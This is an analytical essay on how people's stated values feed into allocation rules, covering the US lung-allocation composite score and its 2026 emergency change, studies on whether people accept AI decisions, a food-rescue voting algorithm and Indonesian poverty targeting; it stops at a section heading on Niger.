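In 2020, 196 people compared six attributes for lung allocation in pairs. According to Alcorn, 44% were transplant-hospital professionals and 31% were patients or recipients' families. They took eight minutes on average, so most probably did not think about it for long. The table compares their weights, counting six groups of participants equally, with the weights implied by the earlier policy and those in the score OPTN adopted.

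| Attribute | Implied by earlier policy | Participants' ratings | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Age (priority for children in the last two columns) | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Biology that makes a match harder to find | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | Not included | 11% | 5% |
| Nearness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 10% |

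The first column comes from an analysis that estimated which weights would best reproduce the old rules' past rankings of candidates. Its 81% weight for nearness is not comparable with the participants' weight, which is one-eighth as large, because the 81% reflects a comparison between a candidate at the donor's hospital and one 4,415 nautical miles away. That may be farther than a lung can feasibly travel. With less extreme distances, nearness still counted more than any other attribute, but for far less than 81%.

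The range matters because it changes how much nearness counts under the same rule. If a rule deducts one point for every 100 nautical miles, nearness is worth about 44 points across 4,415 miles but only five between hospitals 500 miles apart. Participants rated the importance of "placement efficiency" as a goal, and each may have had a different distance in mind.

The ratings do seem to have affected the balance between urgency and survival. The previous lung score, which ranked candidates within the old classes, gave urgency twice as much weight as survival. Every group of participants wanted survival to count for more than that, and the general public almost reversed the ratio, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%. The 2023 score weights the two equally. But the lung committee, the OPTN panel that designed the score, also had to consider its own ratings and the legal requirements, so the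 final weights were not meant to match the survey.

Averaging also hid a disagreement that became important later. Procurement staff, who have to call hospitals and get the lungs there, rated placement efficiency as more important than any other group did, but they counted for one-sixth of the equal-group average.

The score that took effect on 9 March 2023 is a fixed formula and not a learning system. It adds up

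$$S=\sum_k w_k\,r_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the maximum number of points for attribute $k$ and $r_k$ is a number from 0 to 1 that a published scale assigns to the candidate. Statistical estimates of survival supply two of the attributes, but the formula doesn't adjust itself to outcomes or to anybody's choices. The weights change only when OPTN changes the policy.

Early results looked good. The OPTN (2025) summary of a lung committee meeting on 14 October compares the two years before the launch with the two years after the September 2023 correction to the blood-type points. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for types B and O. Transplant rates rose for every blood type, but they rose less for type O than for the others, so the gap widened. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, also report more transplants and fewer waiting-list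 deaths, though Hartwig chaired the lung committee. HRSA disputes that the improvement can be credited to the new score alone.

### The kidney exercise and its fate

OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys from January to March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports 431 participants, of whom 65% were transplant-hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the general public or others. The rest mostly worked in procurement, laboratories or research. Larkin warns that this was not a public opinion survey, and the results are best read as the views of the transplant profession.

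This time, the survey used a patient to represent each attribute. The medically urgent candidate could no longer get dialysis, and the candidate representing placement efficiency was "very nearby", for example, a short drive from the donor's hospital. The eight attributes made 28 pairs to rate. Medical urgency ranked first overall and placement efficiency last.

Four days after the survey opened, OPTN reworded the description of the nearby candidate, telling participants to assume that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. This changed the size of the difference that people were rating, although Larkin calls it a slight update. Anyone who answered before the change could have been comparing a short drive with a somewhat longer one.

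Some participants objected to the comparisons themselves. One pointed out that children can be expected to survive longer after a transplant, so it makes little sense to compare "a child" with "a patient who will live long with this kidney". When attributes overlap like this, a weighted sum may count the same advantage twice.

The committee planned to publish a kidney proposal in 2023. But work on composite scores for organs other than lungs had stopped by the Board's November 2025 meeting, whose summary mentions a discussion about "unpausing" it (OPTN, 2025). The 2022 ratings had therefore not yet been used to rank any kidney patients.

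### Lungs that went to somebody else

Allocation out of sequence happens when an organ goes to somebody other than the candidate next in line. It accounted for about 15% of lungs in 2024, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of the committee's meeting on 17 November. HRSA told the committee that the figure across all organs was one in five, and that about 90% of patients on the waiting list had been affected.

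HRSA objected to the lung score, arguing that departures from the list rose after it took effect, most of all in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new policy had made distribution harder. HRSA saw no comparable fall in compliance in the West, where allocation had changed little. This regional pattern is better evidence than the timing alone, because a nationwide change in habits would not obviously produce it.

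There is also a plausible mechanism. The OPTN (2025) summary of the 30 October meeting reports that the median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 places on a list rose from about eight to 15 after the launch. The first candidate's hospital gets an hour to consider an offer, and each later candidate's hospital gets 30 minutes. Working down to the twentieth place can take more than 11 hours. A procurement organisation running out of time may go straight to a hospital it expects to accept.

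Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Most departures happened near the top of the list, before staff would have had to contact many hospitals. HRSA's representatives suggested that skipping had become a learned behaviour, or that staff who saw a long list of programmes ahead didn't start on it. HRSA also cited a 2025 *JAMA Surgery* study by Halpern and colleagues, which found that lungs allocated out of sequence tended to travel farther than other lungs. If staff were skipping candidates mainly to avoid long journeys, one would expect those lungs to travel less far.

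Other causes may be more important. One procurement representative said their organisation had allocated five lungs out of sequence that year. In four cases, the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit, and in the fifth, a transplant programme had declined late. Committee members noted that a few procurement organisations were responsible for most departures from the list, which suggests that local practice is one cause. Organisations have to give a reason for each departure, but HRSA described the information as low quality.

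In 2024, 22.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants were out of sequence, a higher share than for lungs, although kidneys had no composite score. Departures from the sequence can therefore become common without a composite score. Sharing organs over larger areas might still be part of the cause, and a representative of the national transplant registry agreed that wider sharing and out-of-sequence transplants were correlated across organs.

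Departures from the ranked order don't show that people rejected the values they had endorsed, because the survey participants and the staff who place lungs are mostly different people. A coordinator could agree with every weight and still skip ten candidates because the donor's family can't wait until morning. One committee member thought that a certain percentage of lungs would always have to go out of sequence to keep some from being wasted. We also can't tell from these departures whether patients approve of the rule.

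The case shows that people can endorse the priorities in a rule without anyone having asked whether the rule is workable. No participant rated how many phone calls an allocation should take. The score also can't directly control the number of calls, because it gives each candidate points for their own attributes, while the number of hospitals near the top of the list depends on who else is on it. Points for nearness can reduce the number of hospitals only indirectly.

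Skipping candidates can also undermine the stated values. Candidates with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, so the score gives them extra points. In the analysis that the committee saw in October, type O recipients received 87% of type O donors' lungs when staff followed the list, compared with 78% when they did not.

### An emergency change

In October 2025, the committee wanted to do more for candidates with blood type O. OPTN's Board told it to deal with compliance first, and the committee had about a month to produce options. The committee asked for better monitoring of procurement organisations and faster rollout of measures OPTN had already approved, such as filters that screen out offers a hospital would never accept. It opposed any change to the score that was likely to increase deaths on the waiting list.

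Twelve members voted on 17 November to leave the score unchanged while OPTN monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine picked a 15% weight for placement efficiency with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

HRSA had argued that OPTN must allocate organs in an orderly way, and that non-compliance exposed it to legal claims whose costs took money away from patients. HRSA also expected usable data within about two months of a change. The strongest argument against acting was that departures were already falling towards their pre-2023 level without any change in the score. Board members worried that this improvement might last only as long as procurement organisations knew they were being watched. That worry is reasonable, but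 it is at least as good a reason for closer monitoring as for new weights.

Simulations suggested that the change would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduce the number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. If the number of programmes was the problem, this was a small improvement, because there had been about eight before 2023. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Children and short candidates, who can accept fewer donors' lungs, would receive slightly fewer transplants. The simulation was trained on data that mixed lungs allocated in and out of sequence, so it could not be used to test whether compliance would improve.

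### What the new weights do to two candidates

The change took effect on 7 May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both sets of formulas, so we can calculate how the change affects two invented candidates.

Candidate A is in a hospital 100 nautical miles from the donor and is expected to survive 300 days of the next year without a transplant. Candidate B is 1,000 nautical miles away and is expected to survive 150 days. They are otherwise identical, so their scores can differ only on urgency and placement efficiency.

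The urgency points are

$$w\cdot\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24},$$

where $d$ is the expected number of days and $w$ is the maximum, which fell from 25 to 23.61. The points rise steeply as $d$ gets smaller.

| | Candidate A (nearer) | Candidate B (sicker) |
|---|---|---|
| Old urgency points | 0.81 | 5.90 |
| Old placement points | 8.84 | 7.18 |
| **Old total** | **9.65** | **13.08** |
| New urgency points | 0.76 | 5.57 |
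| New placement points | 13.20 | 3.75 |
| **New total** | **13.96** | **9.32** |

The new formula ranks A above B, reversing the old order. B would have ranked first under the old formula with any expected survival below about 227 days, but now B's expected survival has to be down to about 89 days.

The increase in weight from 10% to 15% explains little of this. Being 100 rather than 1,000 miles away used to be worth 1.66 points. If OPTN had raised the weight and kept the old distance scales, that advantage would have been worth 2.49 points, and B would still have come first. It is now worth 9.45 because the new scale drops sharply between 400 and 1,000 miles. Survey participants who thought nearness should count for 10% never said how quickly the points should fall with distance, which matters much more than the weight in this example.

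### Objections and the public comment

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, wrote to HRSA and OPTN in February with the support of 17 other groups. It asked why the Board had overridden its own experts, and argued that the problem of lungs being allocated out of sequence had largely resolved itself. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation later objected too, saying that a major change needs rigorous evidence that there is a problem and that the remedy works (quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation).

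OPTN invited public comments only after the new score was in use. Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington responded to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* with a letter citing a 2026 analysis in *Chest* by Valapour and colleagues. The analysis found that, after adjustment, West Coast centres already had access to about 30% fewer donors than Midwest centres. The new formula would reduce access in every region and more than double the gap between the best- and worst-placed centres.

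The directors see this as a return to the geographic unfairness that the composite score was meant to reduce. The old rules were also unfair in this way, but the survey participants ranked nearness last and had some reason to expect it to matter less in future.

Neeraj Sinha, a commenter who works for an OPTN member institution, first criticised the change and then partly reversed that view. Sinha argued that giving urgency less relative weight may discourage hospitals from waiting until patients are extremely ill, and so save more years of life over the whole course of the disease. The simulations of waiting-list deaths would not detect such a benefit, and nobody has yet shown that it exists.

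The number of comments isn't a good measure of opinion. Nearly 350 people sent one before the 3 July deadline through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website, which provided a template that took a minute to complete. Some added personal stories, including a woman from Iowa whose transplant had been at least four hours' drive from home. Many people cared enough to object, but the comments don't show what share of patients did.

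The comments did not lead to a prompt decision. Neither the OPTN (2026) agenda for the Board's 16 July meeting nor the OPTN (2026) agenda for 20 August includes the lung score. Under the emergency resolution, the change expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

By then, OPTN should have better evidence about whether the change works. It plans to treat August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period of heightened awareness, so that it doesn't credit the new formula with an improvement that came earlier. It also plans to report results by region. If long lists of distant hospitals caused the departures, compliance should improve most where the new formula shortened those lists the most. According to the OPTN (2026) summary of the June meeting, a Board member asked for a public dashboard showing departures for each organ, and HRSA replied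 that it was still developing one.

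## Whether people accept AI decisions that match their stated values

The dispute over the lung score was mostly about whether its weights worked in practice, so it provides little evidence about how people react when an algorithm follows their own values. An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would estimate each participant's priorities by asking her to choose between many pairs of patients. They would then randomly assign her to see decisions from an algorithm that either follows or departs from those priorities, and record whether she approves of the decisions and what she does about them, such as overruling the algorithm, appealing or continuing to use it.

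Some participants should be told that a committee made the same decisions. Otherwise, researchers could mistake agreement with a decision for acceptance of the algorithm. Researchers also shouldn't describe participants' values to them beforehand, because false descriptions shifted some people's kidney choices in the experiments by Chan and colleagues. The algorithm should match a participant's priorities rather than each of her answers, since some answers will be mistakes.

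Existing surveys and laboratory experiments each cover only part of this design.

### Advice from an AI with similar values

*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest in design, which was on kidney allocation. Participants received no advice, advice from an AI with values similar to their own, or advice from an AI with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on decisions, but participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to change their minds if its values were similar to theirs.

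Both results can be true because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose a similar AI disagrees with someone in 10 cases out of 100 and she changes her decision in 4 of them, while a dissimilar AI disagrees in 50 and she changes her decision in 10. The dissimilar AI changes more of her decisions, but in a smaller share of the disagreements (20% rather than 40%).

This needn't mean that people defer to an AI because it shares their values. An AI with values similar to a person's will mostly disagree with her about close calls, where she is easiest to persuade. Consistent with this explanation, Narayanan and colleagues found that the effect came from the values displayed in the AI's recommendations, not from participants perceiving the AI as similar. They also measured how advice influenced people who were making the decision themselves, not whether people approved of a decision an algorithm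 had already made.

In the second experiment in Li and Xu's *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (2025), 116 young adults completed a standard values questionnaire, then saw charts comparing their values with those of two AI agents or two human agents. They said whose advice they would seek and adopt in imaginary dilemmas about finance, healthcare and personnel. They strongly preferred the agent whose values were closer to theirs, but for dilemmas about values, this preference was weaker when the agents were AIs. Li and Xu worry that people are less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's, though participants may instead have doubted that an AI has values.

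Participants had to pick which of two agents' advice they would adopt, and the charts gave them an obvious reason to prefer one. So the experiment shows which agent people say they would choose, but not whether they would accept a decision from either.

### Agreeing with a verdict and trusting the AI

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) tested whether agreement affects trust, perceived fairness and willingness to act. Across three experiments, 804 participants read about software that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and loan managers. In one scenario, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, a judge was unusually likely to rule against corporations in pollution cases. Liberals would be more likely to welcome an investigation of the loan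 manager, and conservatives an investigation of the judge.

In the first two experiments, participants rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was being fair. In the third, they judged whether the person should be suspended during an investigation. This experiment also measured their attitudes to the specific issue, and they judged the fairness of using AI separately from the fairness of its recommendation.

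A conference abstract for this research, *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, reported that agreeing with a verdict made people more willing to act on it but did not increase trust or perceived fairness. The full results are less clear-cut. In the table, a positive number means people gave higher ratings when the verdict matched their politics or their view of the issue. The numbers are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

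| Experiment | Willingness to act | Trust | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.28) |
| 2 | 0.19 (0 to 0.37) | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.41) |
| 3, LGBTQ+ rights | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | 0.12 (0 to 0.24) | 0.18 for using AI, 0.13 for the recommendation |
| 3, environment | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.14) | 0.16 for using AI, 0.12 for the recommendation |

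In the first experiment, agreement clearly raised only willingness to act, but in the second it raised all three ratings. In the third, it raised every rating except trust in the environmental scenarios. The estimates for trust in the first two experiments are close (0.13 and 0.20), so uncertainty may explain why the first showed no clear effect on trust.

The evidence for an effect on trust is also weaker than the table suggests. For the first two experiments, Liu and Moore assumed beforehand that the effect of agreement was probably about 0.3, which pulls uncertain estimates towards that figure. By a rough calculation, the second experiment's estimate for trust would be about 0.14 without this assumption, and the intervals for trust and willingness to act would both include zero. The third experiment used the first one's results as its starting point, so it isn't a fully independent check.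 Overall, the effect on willingness to act has the best support.

Even that effect may have little to do with accepting AI. Someone who dislikes a judge's rulings may want an investigation no matter who suggests it, and these experiments had no comparison group that read the same verdict from a human. In the third experiment, people with a generally positive view of AI trusted the software more and considered it fairer, but were not clearly more willing to act on its verdicts. Similarly, a respondent in a survey about allocating kidneys might support an algorithm's decision because the patient she preferred got the kidney, and object if it chose someone else.

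### Why people object to machines but hand them decisions

In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported widespread aversion to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when those decisions turned out well. They attributed this aversion to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

More recent research also finds distrust. Myers and Everett (2025) studied AI systems that give moral advice. According to Shryock, in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, people preferred human advisers even when the advice was identical. This is evidence against the idea that matching people's values is enough for them to accept an AI's decisions. Myers and Everett also found that people particularly distrust advisers who give utilitarian advice, which favours the greatest overall benefit, and that they expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian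 than human ones. People could also distrust an allocation score that gives a lot of weight to years of life gained.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, seem to have found the opposite in *Trusting machines with morality*. They asked 800 people, mostly students, to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven children, and they carried out the choices of one participant in ten. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, to an AI in one group and to another participant in the other. Of the 400 people who could delegate to an AI, 68 (17%) did, compared with 27 (7%) of the 400 who could delegate to another participant.

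A second study, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, had the same pattern. When the donation was real, 29.7% delegated to the AI and 15.9% to a person. When it was hypothetical, the figures were 25.9% and 20.7%. The gap was wider when the donation was real, but the hypothetical version also removed the effort of deciding, because people knew they would never have to choose a charity.

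Some studies find that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, while others find that people prefer to delegate such decisions to machines. The findings differ partly because the studies compare AI with different alternatives. Someone considering whether a machine should make medical decisions probably compares it with a doctor, whereas Hüholt and Szech's participants compared it with a stranger who had no special expertise.

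Delegation also relieves the decider of a burden that an onlooker giving an opinion doesn't have. In the second study, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI. Hüholt and Szech describe a 2024 study of a fictional layoff in which people in the role of those affected tended to favour a human decision-maker. Interviews in that study suggested that people delegated to AI mainly to feel less responsible.

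The average opinion of AI can be negative even if a substantial minority would delegate to it. In the second study, more than two-thirds of the people who could delegate to an AI made the decision themselves. When the AI was available and the donation was real, participants rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 on a five-point scale, below the midpoint. Most people can doubt AI even when more people delegate a decision to it than to a stranger.

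In the first study, most of the extra delegation to the AI came with a belief that it was more competent. About 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, and only one said this of another participant. Similar numbers delegated to hand over responsibility, about 13 to the AI and about 12 to another participant, which suggests that responsibility wasn't the main difference between the groups.

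Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief was partly an excuse. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Among people who could delegate only to a human, whether the donation was real made no difference to these ratings. This is decent evidence that people adjust their beliefs to justify delegating, but the adjustment is small.

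None of this shows that people accept an AI that shares their values. Hüholt and Szech trained their AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, but they told nobody how it worked. To test the conflict with Bigman and Gray more directly, researchers could ask the same people for both an opinion and a choice about the same decision, with the same human alternative.

### Making a moral decision or applying an agreed rule

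People's reactions may also depend on what they think the AI is doing. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from upholding a rule that someone else has already settled, such as a company's ban on forced labour among its suppliers. Across five studies, people evaluated AIs that upheld such rules more positively than humans who did the same, apparently because they thought the AIs had no ulterior motives.

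A hospital could describe an allocation algorithm as software that chooses who gets a kidney, or as software that applies priorities set by a committee. The 20 people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* often had the second in mind. Most thought AI could assist doctors with kidney allocation, for example by filtering patients by fixed criteria or carrying out a strategy that experts had chosen. Some hoped it would be more impartial than they were, including people who worried that being a parent made them favour patients with children. But the interviewers had told everyone at the start that they were studying whether and how AI could help, and nobody saw an AI make a decision.

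If people object less to AI applying rules than to AI making them, asking the public for its values could increase acceptance, even among people whose priorities differ from the rules, by showing where the rules came from. This is only a guess, since Nyilasy and colleagues did not study organ allocation.

### Attitudes to AI in liver allocation

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 British adults online. Of these, 69% found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84% for AI in medicine generally. The sample was small, so the percentages are rough estimates, and they reflect attitudes in 2023 or earlier.

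Most participants thought AI would be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans. But 73% thought it was less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases, and 62% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Fear of dehumanisation predicted people's overall view most strongly, while beliefs about consistency did not clearly predict it. Telling people that an algorithm applies the same rule to everyone may therefore persuade few of those who object to it.

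About 73% of respondents disagreed that AI allocation would make them less likely to donate their organs, and 10.5% agreed. Even a small fall in donations could cause more deaths than a slightly better ranking would prevent. However, Kessler and Roth's work on donor registration gives reason to doubt that hypothetical answers about donation match what people would do.

The survey also asked which facts should affect priority. Participants mostly favoured medical factors such as urgency and likely survival, whether the decision-maker was a committee or an AI. Most said past crime, gender and social disadvantage should not count. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues collected participants' priorities and views of AI in one session, but never showed them an AI that followed or ignored those priorities.

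Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues came closer to answering this question in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025) by asking about both a principle and its application. Of 172 British adults, 79% said that patients who were more likely to take their medication should get priority. Half the participants then judged a decision to give a patient lower priority for being unlikely to take their medication, and 70% found it acceptable. In the other half, 92% accepted lower priority based on a prediction unrelated to behaviour.

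The 22-point gap matters because a formula based only on predicted survival gives two patients the same score if they are equally likely to lose the liver, even if the risk comes from an immune reaction in one and missed pills in the other. Some people who support maximising survival may object when they learn why a particular patient ranks low. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether the people who objected had endorsed that principle a few minutes earlier.

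People also care about who remains answerable for a decision. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, cites studies in which British transplant recipients were generally open to AI but wary of its unsupervised use for high-stakes tasks. In a Singaporean survey of 596 people, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, responsibility and explainability most influenced choices between hypothetical medical AI systems. The survey did not vary whether a system's priorities matched the respondent's.

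### People who depend on the decision

People can approve of a rule for society but reject it for themselves. In the classic example, a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues that Hüholt and Szech recount, respondents approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but did not want such a car for themselves. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, and respondents were not making an actual purchase. But it shows why a designer has to know whether respondents imagined being a passenger or a pedestrian.

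In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that processes benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more claims. In the first two studies, participants answered on a slider from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program").

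In the American study, claims took eight weeks without AI, and people accepted a 2.4-point loss of accuracy for each week saved. In the British study, claims took four weeks, and people accepted a 5-point loss for each week saved. A week is 12.5% of the American wait and 25% of the British one, so both groups gave up about 0.2 points of accuracy for each 1% cut in waiting time. The rate was also 0.2 in a third study, which expressed speed as a percentage. If people respond to percentages, an agency that applied the British rate per week to an eight-week wait would accept about twice as many extra errors as the public would.

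These rates measure how people trade speed against accuracy, not whether they want AI at all. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the British average was 45.4, slightly in favour of the humans.

Current claimants were less willing to let AI decide than other people, by an average of 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. In the third study, where people chose between two AI programs, claimants gave accuracy almost as much weight as others did, but gave the faster decisions that agencies advertise only about half as much. This suggests that their reluctance doesn't come from a greater fear of wrongful rejection. Careless answers can't easily explain the pattern either, since they would have reduced both weights in the same proportion.

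The overall average doesn't show this disagreement. If claimants are 20% of a representative sample and score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. An agency that followed the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people who don't receive the benefit.

Other people can't reliably predict claimants' answers either. In the British study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, even though they could earn money for accurate predictions. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a claimant did not clearly improve their predictions. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly on average. The non-claimants' error is small, but it would make an agency that relied on their predictions too confident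 that claimants are willing to use AI.

Dong and colleagues also told some British participants that claimants could seek redress after an unfair rejection. Participants believed this, but it did not make them more willing to use AI. In both groups, the trade-offs people disliked most were also the ones they said would most reduce their trust in the government. These answers were about an imaginary programme, so they do not show how people respond when an algorithm actually allocates something.

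### Opposition that better results may not change

Matching an AI's decisions to people's priorities can't satisfy someone who thinks a machine should not make the decision at all. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants in two studies did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would oppose it even if it proved beneficial.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, was designed to measure how common and how strong such opposition is. Chan and Kurtis planned to survey about 1,500 Americans on AI judges or autonomous weapons, with or without human oversight. Participants who rejected the AI would be told of increasingly large improvements in performance, equal treatment or cost until they accepted it or rejected it even with a 100% improvement.

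The trial also includes a choice with real consequences. The researchers set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in courts or weapons. Participants could cancel, reduce, increase or double the donation, but would earn less than if they left it unchanged. However, only one participant's choice would count. Doubling the donation would cost that person a 75-cent bonus, so with 1,500 participants, each could express strong opposition at an expected cost of only a twentieth of a cent.

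Chan and Kurtis planned to collect data between 15 and 29 May, but do not appear to have published any results. Their design can estimate how many people reject AI regardless of its performance. It doesn't include algorithms tailored to each participant's priorities, so it can't estimate how many would change their minds if the AI's decisions matched their values.

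## How recipients responded when algorithms allocated real goods

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further than the laboratory studies and built an algorithm from the priorities of people it would affect. *WeBuildAI* describes their year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens and finds volunteers to drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Staff dispatchers chose who got each donation, often based on convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread donations more fairly, but sending food to needier neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for its volunteers.

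### Models that vote on each delivery

The project had 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions covered eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and time since the organisation's last delivery. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's answers.

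Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and later chose whether their rule or the model fitted to their answers represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model. One of the other five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

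The two methods also elicited different priorities. One employee's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her paired choices favoured short trips, because the pairs reminded her of the charity's daily work. She chose the model fitted to her paired choices. Lee and colleagues suggest that people express their ideals when writing rules and consider practical constraints when judging cases. Realistic questions may therefore measure the constraints people have learned to accept as well as their values.

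For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives an organisation $m-k$ points for ranking $k$th out of $m$. On average, participants proposed giving employees 46 of 100 votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

Suppose three organisations could take a donation, and the models within each group agree:

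| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | Church | Shelter | Pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Church | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Pantry | Church |

The shelter wins with 130 points, ahead of the church with 111 and the pantry with 59. Only 30 votes rank it first, but the rule rewards options that nobody ranks last. Three employees share 46 votes and eight recipient organisations share 24, so one employee's model counts about five times as much as one recipient organisation's. The people who eat the food had no models of their own and were represented by staff at the recipient organisations.

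### Simulated deliveries and real interviews

The evidence about outcomes comes from a simulation in which the researchers reran 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the algorithm's choices with the dispatchers'. With the algorithm, the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and the median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%.

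The more even distribution is weak evidence that the participants' values affected the allocation, because choosing organisations at random lowered the Gini index even further, to 32. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered, and almost any program would have corrected that. The shift towards poorer neighbourhoods is better evidence, since random choice would not favour them. A simulation also can't show whether volunteers would accept the new trips.

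The evidence about fairness and trust comes from interviews. Participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made them trust it and the algorithm more, and eight came to view the charity more sympathetically. But they had spent hours building the algorithm with the researchers who interviewed them, and the study had no comparison group of people who had no say in the design.

One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that the employees' models gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Although she didn't share the values in those models, she still considered the algorithm fair because everybody had helped to make it.

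Lee and colleagues tried the program with participants on a researcher's laptop and named deployment as their next step, so none of the results come from actual use. Their study shows that people can build such an algorithm and like the process, but it doesn't show how an organisation reacts when the algorithm sends the organisation's usual delivery to somebody else.

### Ranking the poor in Indonesia

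Governments have tested reactions to real allocations on a much larger scale, though with simpler algorithms. Indonesia had good reason to do so, because its national cash programme chose recipients partly by formula and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part after protests over who was listed.

In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government to compare three ways of choosing who would receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage. They ran the comparison in neighbourhoods averaging 54 households, across 640 villages.

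- In some villages, officials used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how much a household consumes from facts such as its type of roof and whether it owns a motorbike.
- In others, residents ranked every household from richest to poorest at a meeting. A facilitator held up name cards, asked which of two households was better off, and hung the cards in order on a string.
- In the rest, residents ranked everyone, but officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom and made the final selection.

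The researchers counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line of about $2 a day got nothing or a household above it got the money. In the table, the figure for the second and third methods is the formula's average plus each method's estimated difference from it.

| | Formula | Residents | Residents, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
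| Correlation with residents' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 3.04 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| People who would add a poor household to the list | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| Complaints in the village comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the village head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The residents' lists were slightly less accurate by the government's standard, but people liked them better and complained much less. Complaints are especially useful evidence because they record what people did, not just what they told an interviewer.

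Accuracy was judged by the government's definition of poverty, which didn't fully match residents' values. Residents had information about their neighbours' spending that the formula lacked, but they cared about more than spending. For example, they considered a widow poorer than other people who consumed the same amount, and they generally gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. Some of the choices counted as errors were therefore deliberate departures from the government's definition.

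### A different result in Niger

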